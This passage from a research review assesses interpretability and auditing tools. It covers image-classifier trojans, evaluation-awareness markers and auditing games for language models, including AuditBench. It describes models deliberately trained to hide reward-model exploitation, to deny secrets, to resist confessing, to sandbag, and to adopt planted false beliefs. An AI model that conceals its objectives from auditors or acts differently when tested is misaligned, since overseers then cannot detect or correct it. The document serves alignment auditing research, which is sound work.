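| Triggers | 4.8% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

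On Triggers, none of the three did detectably better than guessing, and neither did the probe on EvalAwareBench. The BBH scores are suspect because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any tool in the table. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the tools' performance, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best versions by their scores on the same benchmarks. They also put the activation oracle's questions to the original model, which lacked the oracle's special training. The original model's best version reached a median of 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the oracle, so most of the oracle's small advantage over guessing did not depend on training it to read activations.

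### Is the marker a fair label?

The best evidence for the marker comes from changing what the model is told. The marker appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model was being evaluated raised this to 94.3%. A sentence saying that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to below 1% on every benchmark tested, including MMLU, so the marker is not just a response to multiple-choice questions.

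Without such a sentence, though, the marker tracks only one kind of awareness. The original model sometimes remarks that a question looks like a test question, and sometimes that the user seems to be testing it. Donnelly and colleagues compared these remarks with the marker over 3,176 prompts. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.42 for remarks about test questions, but −0.09 for remarks about the user's intention. Remarks about the user's intention are common on safety benchmarks, where the marker is rare. This kind of awareness also matters more for safety, because a model that suspects the user is testing it has a reason to hide what it would otherwise do.

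The further training may have caused this. The researchers kept only answers that already had the marker as examples of evaluation, and only WildChat answers without it as examples of deployment. This would have strengthened whatever cues the model was already using, mostly the format of the question. The marker also generalizes poorly to unfamiliar settings. In simulated office scenarios where a model can take actions such as blackmailing someone, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that the model has not noticed a test.

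Faulty labels lower the score that even a perfect detector could reach, according to the formula given above for Liars' Bench. Assuming the marker is always right when present, a perfect detector's AUROC would drop to 0.66 only if the model had noticed the test in 68% of the unmarked answers. On Triggers, the figure would be about 95%. The original model remarked on being tested, in either sense, on at most 35% of the Triggers prompts. It may have noticed more tests than it mentioned, but label errors alone could explain these results only if they were extremely common. More likely, the tools miss most of what determines the marker.

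Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents evaluation, so that tools built on the original model target the wrong representation. But a direction computed from the original model, as the difference between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe real use, still steered the organism, which is evidence against a complete change. Adding the direction raised the marker's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. Yet the same direction was a poor detector, with a median AUROC of 0.485. As on AxBench, steering performance did not match detection performance. Bajwa and Poesio found a milder mismatch for deception in a small Llama model, where difference-in-means directions steered best and logistic regression detected best, though the order was reversed for sycophancy.

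## Planted faults in image classifiers and the people who looked for them

Before language models became the main subject, researchers planted faults in image classifiers and asked people to find them. The main studies date from 2020 to 2023. Their classifiers and many of their tools are now old, but some of the studies scored explanations automatically and also measured how well people did with the same explanations. Few studies of language models have done both.

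Most of the tools were attribution methods, which produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer. Some calculate how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover up parts of the image and record how the answer changes.

### Automatic scores and human accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label. As a control, one group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. A third of the images were correctly labelled, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial, meaning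 slightly altered to fool the classifier.

| Extra help | Accuracy, general images (ImageNet) | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On general images, similar training images helped significantly more than GradCAM, and the heatmaps did about as well as the control that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, similar images and extremal perturbation both made people perform significantly worse. Much of the harm from similar images came from the adversarial photos, for which the similar images often showed a nearly identical breed. On unaltered dog photos, weighted by how often each kind occurs, people with similar images scored 82.9% and the classifier alone scored 81.1%.

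Nguyen and colleagues also scored the GradCAM and extremal perturbation heatmaps with three standard measures of how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations between these scores and human accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on general images and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case.

This is weaker evidence against automatic scores than it looks. The correlation was calculated across images, not across methods, and only about two people viewed each image and heatmap, so the measure of human accuracy was very noisy. If its reliability was 0.4, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as 0.22. The box is also not planted ground truth, so an accurate heatmap for a classifier that recognises cows by the grass would get a bad score.

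*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether faithfulness scores predict how useful heatmaps are to people. These scores measure how far a classifier's confidence falls when the pixels marked as important are removed. The study recruited 1,150 people, who studied a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers on new images. One classifier had a known fault of telling huskies from wolves by the background. By the last session, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. But none of the six heatmap methods helped people understand why a classifier failed on ImageNet photos. The faithfulness scores did not predict when a method would be useful.

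### Cues that people had not been told about

A heatmap can show that a classifier relies on snow or grass, if the person reading it looks at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted this kind of fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When given only the backgrounds, with no animal in them, the resulting classifier still predicted the matching label 97% of the time.

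The recovery score depended heavily on the definition of the correct heatmap. One definition put all the importance on the background behind the animal. The other used the heatmap that the method being tested produced for the background alone. The VarGrad method scored 0.08 out of 1 under the first definition and 0.98 under the second.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each one. With three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. People were suspicious of the classifier that relied on backgrounds, but some still recommended it. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The heatmaps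 are unlikely to have helped, since in the bird-and-dog tests the heatmaps looked much the same whether a training image had the right label or the wrong one.

In a real audit, nobody tells the auditor which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur in X-rays and dog photos. To make sure that a classifier used the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had placed in other classes and measured

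$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{answer becomes } j \text{ when the cue is added}),$$

where $j$ is the class that went with the cue in training. A classifier counted as faulty above 0.85 and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The heatmaps often marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it when the classifier did not. On dog photos, the plain gradient method's heatmaps scored 0.71 for similarity to the tag's true location with the faulty classifier and 0.76 with the normal one, so an auditor who trusted them would have judged both classifiers faulty. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blur.

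In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Participants in half of the conditions received a warning about possible spurious cues. SmoothGrad is a heatmap method, TCAV measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user names, and influence functions list the training images that most affected an answer. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, warned |
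|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the faulty classifier, but SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower its median rating by a point. Only warned users of TCAV clearly rejected it. SmoothGrad's heatmaps had matched the tag on dog photos with a score of 0.76, which is high on the paper's scale, yet even warned SmoothGrad users gave the faulty classifier a 3.

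*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied with a different measure and argued that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But measuring whether explanations contain information about these cues doesn't show that people will notice it.

People can also find some planted cues without seeing the classifier's internals. In *Two4Two* (2021), a pilot study with computer-generated figures, 30 people used a simple example-based baseline. A planted colour bias was found by 43% of them and a rotation bias by 47%. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) compared two more elaborate methods with a baseline that used only the classifier's outputs. People could not identify the relevant properties from automatically discovered concepts. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer, were not significantly better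 than the baseline.

### Finding trojans

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face meant to make the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Four used a visual style, such as jaguar skin, and four used an ordinary object, such as a fork. The patches worked at least 92% of the time, but the objects worked only 31 to 43% of the time.

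Attribution methods can reveal a trigger only in an image that contains it, so Casper and colleagues supplied such images and measured how well each method's heatmap matched the trigger patch. Their baseline was an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier. Of 16 attribution methods, only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat this baseline.

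Feature-synthesis tools don't need an image with the trigger, because they build or search for images that push the classifier towards a given answer. The researchers tested seven existing tools and two of their own on 1,000 people. Each group of 100 saw the output of one tool, or of all nine, and picked each trigger from eight options. People who saw the best single tool's output picked the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. No tool worked for the style trojans. The group that saw all nine tools' output did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

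Even 49% may overstate how useful the tools would be in practice. The tools were given the wrong answer each trojan produced, while someone checking an unfamiliar classifier would have a thousand classes to consider. In a multiple-choice test, people can also choose correctly because a useless image happens to look more like the right option than the others. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with one tool whose output was essentially noise. They add that trojans create unusually strong associations and may therefore be easier to find than natural faults.

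The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP chose the right trigger less often and less consistently than people did, so the researchers recommend human trials for now.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition in which one entry beat the 49% record, though style trojans remained hard to identify. Contestants also had to name four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, without multiple-choice options, and two of the five entries found all four. Contestants could use any method, so the result shows that skilled people can find such triggers but not how much the tools helped.

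One of the two successful entries used *TextCAVs* (2024). This method turns a concept's name into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how strongly a class responds to it. Its automated version looks for concepts that affect the trojaned classifier but not a clean one.

### Predicting the AI and making a decision

Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by how well people predicted a classifier's answers, but nobody needs such predictions for their own sake. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on this proxy task match those on a real decision. They used photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a given percentage of fat and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

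In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation used similar meals or ingredients, and 62% preferred similar meals. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Of those who saw both explanations, 63% preferred ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with similar meals, a difference in accuracy that the proxy task had not shown.

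The likely reason is that predicting the AI takes the effort of studying its explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can accept the advice without studying the explanation. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. This fits the theory, since talking about an explanation forces people to consider it.

The study covered only two kinds of explanation, too few to estimate how often proxy tasks mislead. How useful the explanations appear also depends on the baseline. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. Explanations therefore improved on advice alone, but accepting every piece of advice would have given about 75%.

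### Changing only the accuracy of the explanation

The earlier studies compared methods whose heatmaps differed in many ways besides accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only accuracy. They generated wavy lines, each with a planted peak or valley that determined a simulated AI's answer. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the planted region, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 people predicted the AI's answers on 20 new lines.

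| Overlap with the planted region | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

This is unusually direct evidence that recovery can affect usefulness, at least on a proxy task. But the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and below 70% performance had little room to fall, since guessing gives 50%. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed near chance.

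The result is compatible with the weak correlations in the earlier photo studies. People who can recognise a dog can judge the label "dog" without an accurate heatmap, but people looking at a meaningless line must rely on the heatmap.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic scores for counterfactuals match people's ratings only weakly, even when the scores are combined. But people's ratings are also a doubtful standard, because in the study by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings tracked their success only when the heatmap was fully correct.

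### What carries over to language models

The weakness of heatmaps can carry over to text. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave film reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. People often read attention weights as a measure of each word's importance, but the articles received 8.6% of the model's total attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

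Hiding the planted fault from the person looking for it also carries over to audits of language models. So does comparing the faulty model with a clean one, which is the idea behind model diffing, though this requires access to a version without the fault.

The success rates in these studies don't apply to language models. An image classifier can't answer questions about itself, so the studies had no equivalent of interviewing the model, which is often the baseline that methods for language models have to beat. Many auditors are also now AI agents, which don't share people's reluctance to study an explanation but can still neglect one, as some did in AuditBench.

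## Finding planted behaviours in language models

Auditing games test whether interpretability tools help an auditor find a behaviour planted in a language model. The games score the auditor's conclusion, not the tools' output.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Sam Marks and others at Anthropic published the game that much later work builds on. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams detected the hidden objective. Their AuditBench extends the game to many more models.

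*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. The model learned from invented documents that reward models favour 52 unusual habits, such as recommending films, urging people to vote and writing numbers with needless decimal places. Further training rewarded most of these habits but left out five as a check. The model took up those five as well, so it had apparently learned to please reward models, not just to repeat a list of habits. The documents also claimed that reward models punish answers that admit to such flaws, so the model had a reason to be secretive. An auditor who noticed the film recommendations still had to work out why the model made them.

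People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave it to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%, which is about the chance that at least one of four independent agents would win. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may win less often on new models.

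Interpretability was key to the agent's wins, and so was semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. Semantic search needs no access to activations. An agent that notices an odd habit can search for training documents about it.

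Marks found semantic search a good baseline in the original game too, and he counts this against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular. The researchers had also trained that game's SAE on the audited model's own activations and on the invented documents, an advantage that an auditor may lack. A public SAE is less likely to have a latent for errors in reward models.

Using a public SAE, the researchers behind the replication added up how strongly each latent fired at the start of the model's replies and examined the top 20. One latent fired wherever the model used one of the habits, whether it was recommending a film or urging people to vote, and also on the invented documents. It therefore connected behaviours with nothing obvious in common. But in the original Llama model the same latent fires mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so its usual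 label would be unlikely to make an auditor think of reward models. The researchers also knew the habits before they looked, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditing team. The replication is evidence that an SAE can pick up a planted objective, but it doesn't show that the SAE would have been useful in an audit.

Two black-box methods did worse on the rebuilt model than on the original. The first, user sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The second has it continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original game, they revealed information about the habits in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the model had learned to conceal its objective.

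### Secrets that a model denies having

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared black-box and white-box tools on three simpler secrets. One model gives hints about a secret word that it never says. Another follows a coded instruction hidden in the prompt, for example to answer with great enthusiasm, but won't reveal the instruction. A third answers as though the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. On tasks that require the secret, all three did about as well as a model that had been given it openly, so they had learned it.

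The auditor was a language model smaller than the one it audited. It saw one exchange and the output of one tool. It then had one guess at the word or the gender, or up to five guesses at the instruction. For the instruction, a judge scored how close the best guess was.

An SAE activates too many latents to show an auditor all of them, so the researchers ranked them by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

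where $\bar a_f$ is the average activation of latent $f$ on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of all text on which it fires. A latent with an average activation of 2 that fires on a tenth of all tokens scores 4.6. One with an average of only 1 that fires on a thousandth of them scores 6.9 and ranks higher. The auditor received either the latents' labels or the vocabulary tokens closest to their directions.

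The table shows the auditor's score in percent. "Indirect" prompts made an ordinary request, such as asking for a hint, and "direct" prompts demanded the secret. "Nearest tokens" lists the vocabulary items closest to the activation itself. Guessing the gender at random gives 50%.

| Information for the auditor | Word, indirect | Word, direct | Instruction, indirect | Instruction, direct | Gender, indirect | Gender, direct |
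|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Nearest tokens | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| SAE, labels | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| SAE, tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Prefilling | not tested | 4.3 | not tested | 95.9 | not tested | 95.5 |
| User sampling | not tested | 7.2 | not tested | 96.8 | not tested | 97.7 |

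Cywiński and colleagues conclude that black-box methods were best in all three settings, which is true of the direct prompts, the only ones on which they tested those methods. For the instruction and the gender, the black-box methods did so much better that the choice of prompt hardly matters, but it does matter for the secret word. No method worked well when a direct prompt demanded the word, probably because the model can refuse without representing the word internally. When the prompt asked for a hint, the logit lens and two other white-box tools doubled the auditor's success rate to about 85%, far above the 7% that the best black-box method achieved on direct prompts. An auditor who wanted the word would therefore do best to ask for a hint and read the activations, or perhaps just to ask for several hints. The researchers concede that a longer conversation could uncover the secrets, and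 they found that prefilling worked notably better when it asked for the word in another language.

The two SAE rows use the same kind of SAE and the same ranking formula, but labels worked much better for finding the gender and tokens worked much better for finding the word. A recovery score that compares an SAE's directions with the true ones would be the same whether the output was labels or tokens, so it couldn't predict which would help.

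A control experiment showed that bad output easily misleads a weak auditor. When the researchers took the white-box information from the original model, which had no secret word, the auditor's success at guessing the word fell from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%. The auditor would have done better without the tool. In an earlier version of the study, the white-box tools were unrealistically effective on the secret word because the researchers had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

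### AuditBench

Three secrets are too few to show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to make 56 target models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that show it, and half from invented documents that describe it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, half of them more thoroughly than the rest.

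Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only with a particular topic or user. One model favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then listed ten possible behaviours. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. The agent audited every target 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

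The first configuration was ordinary chat. The other 12 each added one tool:

- Four were black-box tools: prefilling, user sampling, text completion (the model continues raw text with no chat format) and the results of Petri, an existing auditing agent that runs preset scenarios.
- Five were white-box tools: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two steering vectors, one for honesty and one derived from prefilled confessions.
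- Three were assisted versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent saw all of the target's responses.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with the three assisted tools, in which another model used a technique on its behalf, succeeding in 58.0% of runs with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. Without assistance, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

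AuditBench lacks a control for this comparison in which a second model writes 100 varied prompts for ordinary chat. Besides applying a special technique, an assisted tool collects far more answers than the agent would gather itself, and its outputs don't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. Part of the gain may come from asking more and better questions, rather than from prefilling or text completion. Asking more and better questions is still a black-box method, so this would not help the case for interpretability.

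Assisted text completion's success rate, 58.0% on average, also varied widely between targets. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the models had the lighter training against confession and 82.6% when they had the more thorough training. On models trained on conversations, its average works out at only about 31%. When those models had the more thorough training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

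### Where the white-box tools helped

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with the lighter training against confession. On these, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs, and the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%. The activation oracle and the prefill-based steering vector were the best of the five, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On conversation-trained models with the lighter training, the white-box average was about the same as chat's. On models with the more thorough training, the white-box average was lower than chat's, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained models.

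The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. Honesty steering was harmful, with an overall success rate of 22.3%.

The SAE's one clear success was on the document-trained model that is biased against AI regulation, where it raised detection from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Its latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until a bias against regulating AI in particular became obvious. For a single target chosen in advance, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from many, so luck may explain part of the difference, but the latents led the agent to the right questions, which is good evidence that the SAE helped.

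However, three other tools did better on the same target. Assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each had 15 successes, and the activation oracle had 14. The researchers had also used this target, along with 11 others, to adjust their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE latents the agent sees. The SAE's best case was therefore not a fully independent test, though this probably made little difference because they set one threshold for all 12 models.

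In a second case, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Chat rarely uncovered this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools, including the SAE, helped. Assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, uncovered it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how it responded to people from different companies and find the favouritism.

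AuditBench's design may explain part of this failure. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read the target's activations on 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen beforehand, and the agent couldn't run these tools on its own prompts. If a behaviour depends on the user's employer, the activations on a general prompt may contain no trace of it. An auditor who could write prompts about a suspected topic and read the activations on them might get more from the same tools. AuditBench therefore shows only that SAEs are seldom useful when the auditor gets a fixed report from them.

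The scoring has limits too. An agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. Some heatmaps produced this kind of false alarm on normal image classifiers.

The models can also have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their first version and found that in about a fifth of them, the target model had added an invented user reply after its own answer. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor would have earned no credit for reporting this real fault, because only the planted behaviour counted. The researchers say the final models may still have unplanned quirks inherited from Llama.

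### From a tool's output to the agent's success

In the same study, the researchers also applied nine of the tools and plain prompting to the targets without an agent, using fixed inputs, and scored the outputs in two ways. This comes close to testing whether recovery predicts usefulness.

In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5, which also powered the agent, received all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses at the behaviour. In the second, a stronger model that already knew the planted behaviour read each output separately. This model judged whether the output revealed the behaviour or pointed to the right area clearly enough that further questions would probably uncover it. A tool passed for a given target if at least 10% of its outputs met this standard.

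Sheshadri and colleagues then compared these standalone scores with how often the agent succeeded when it had the tool. They found the tool-to-agent gap, in which good standalone evidence often failed to improve the agent's results. They demonstrate the gap with examples and don't report a rank correlation between the two measures.

Both scores use the same planted behaviours and the same kinds of tool, so this study provides better evidence on the question than almost any other. But the two standalone scores measure whether a tool's output is informative about a behaviour, not whether an SAE's directions match the model's features, as recovery scores on artificial activations do. The gap is therefore between having good evidence and reaching a correct conclusion, and it doesn't show whether a more accurate SAE would produce better evidence.

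The inputs also differed for the SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens. The standalone tests used activations from a single prompt that asked the model about its goal, while the agent received results from 50 prompts. This difference, rather than how the agent used the evidence, may explain some of the gap.

The first cause the researchers give is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The assisted version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but on those same behaviours the agent with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway. In an earlier account of AuditBench, the researchers report that agents often used even a productive tool only 5 to 10 times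 before going back to ordinary conversation.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Petri's preset scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped agents identify the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified the model with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Overall, access to Petri's results reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

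Honesty steering shows most clearly how a standalone score can mislead. The researchers chose the strength of the steering vector based on how often the steered answers gave strong evidence of the planted behaviour, while keeping the text coherent. The agent then did much worse with the vector than without it, because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The strong-evidence test doesn't penalise these false admissions, so a tool can pass it when a tenth of its outputs are informative, even if the rest are misleading. An auditor who doesn't know the answer needs both recall and precision, in the terms used for SAE latents, but the test measures only recall.

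The third cause is that recognising evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. One example is the SAE's latent for competitive programming on the model that cheats by hardcoding test cases. Agents can also misread black-box evidence. One target becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

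The difficulty of forming a hypothesis affects the two standalone tests differently. In the strong-evidence test, the judge is given the answer, so it can recognise a clue that would mean little to an auditor. In the other test, Haiku has to guess the behaviour without being given the answer, as the agent does. If Haiku can name the behaviour from a tool's outputs alone but the agent with that tool can't, the difficulty of forming a hypothesis is unlikely to be the main reason. Underuse of the tool, distraction or the difference in inputs would explain the failure better.

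### Is the agent or the tool at fault?

*AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes the investigating agent as the bottleneck and warns that AuditBench's findings may not generalise well because Haiku 4.5 is quite a weak auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues also think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Results from the assisted tools support this view, since they improved sharply when another model took over decisions that the agent made badly.

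A stronger agent would not necessarily make white-box tools more competitive, because it would also ask better questions in ordinary chat and so raise the baseline that every tool has to beat. Whether SAEs or activation oracles improved relative to chat would depend on how much of their evidence chat can't provide. In a sandbagging game by Jordan Taylor and co-workers (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, which suggests that conversation does have limits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it remains unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

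One response to the gap is to judge auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's performance on a standard set of games, rather than by standalone scores. Marks proposed this in August 2025 in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. It would have immediately revealed the problem with honesty steering. But Sheshadri and colleagues found full agent runs too resource-intensive for testing every design decision, so they built the standalone tests. Standalone scores can still be useful for discarding tools whose outputs contain nothing relevant, as long as researchers use full games to choose among the rest. The scores would be a better filter if they also penalised false leads.

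Even a better filter would depend on the models used to calibrate it. *How to train your model organism* scores the relevance of a tool's raw outputs separately from the agent's success, using clinical models with a planted gender or racial bias. Among the models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens produced less relevant output when the model had kept more of its original chat quality (ρ = −0.40). Among those with a racial bias, it produced more relevant output when the model was more accurate at the task it was trained on (ρ = 0.49). The lens can therefore look informative or uninformative depending on how the experimenters made the model.

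## How the method of planting changes the result

In AuditBench, white-box tools helped mainly with models trained on documents, which suggests that some ways of planting a behaviour make it easier to find. If planting leaves traces that ordinary training does not, a tool can score well by finding those traces and then fail on a behaviour that arose in another way.

### Documents and conversations

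Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic introduced synthetic document fine-tuning in 2025. Experimenters have a language model write news articles, textbook passages and scripts set in a world where some claim is true, for example that a cake should bake at 450°F. They then train the target model to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained once on each of 10,000 documents per false fact. The documents need not show an assistant answering a user, so the model has to apply the claim in its own conversations without having seen examples of this.

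According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), a model is most likely to adopt a planted claim if the documents agree with one another and reinforce the claim directly. Whether the sources look credible hardly matters. Smith and colleagues note that the method sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims.

Training on conversations is more direct. The experimenters collect prompts with answers that show the behaviour, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For example, a prompt might ask about dinner and the answer might recommend risotto. A less common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour an answer that shows the behaviour over an answer to the same prompt that doesn't.

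Experimenters usually plant concepts after the model's ordinary training, using data about little else. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that companies don't train their models this way. Narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, and may make the model represent the planted concepts too strongly everywhere. Slocum ran into the second problem when he planted false facts to build auditing tests. The tests were too easy because his models brought up the facts in loosely related conversations, and an informal logit lens analysis found the facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them.

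### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues followed their analysis with a systematic study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), of 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents. The others included models trained on bad medical or financial advice and models that keep a secret word.

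The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a passage, $N$ is 10,000, and $j$ is one of the first five token positions. The activations come from the middle layer. The passages are unrelated to the planted subject, so one might expect the average to contain little information about it.

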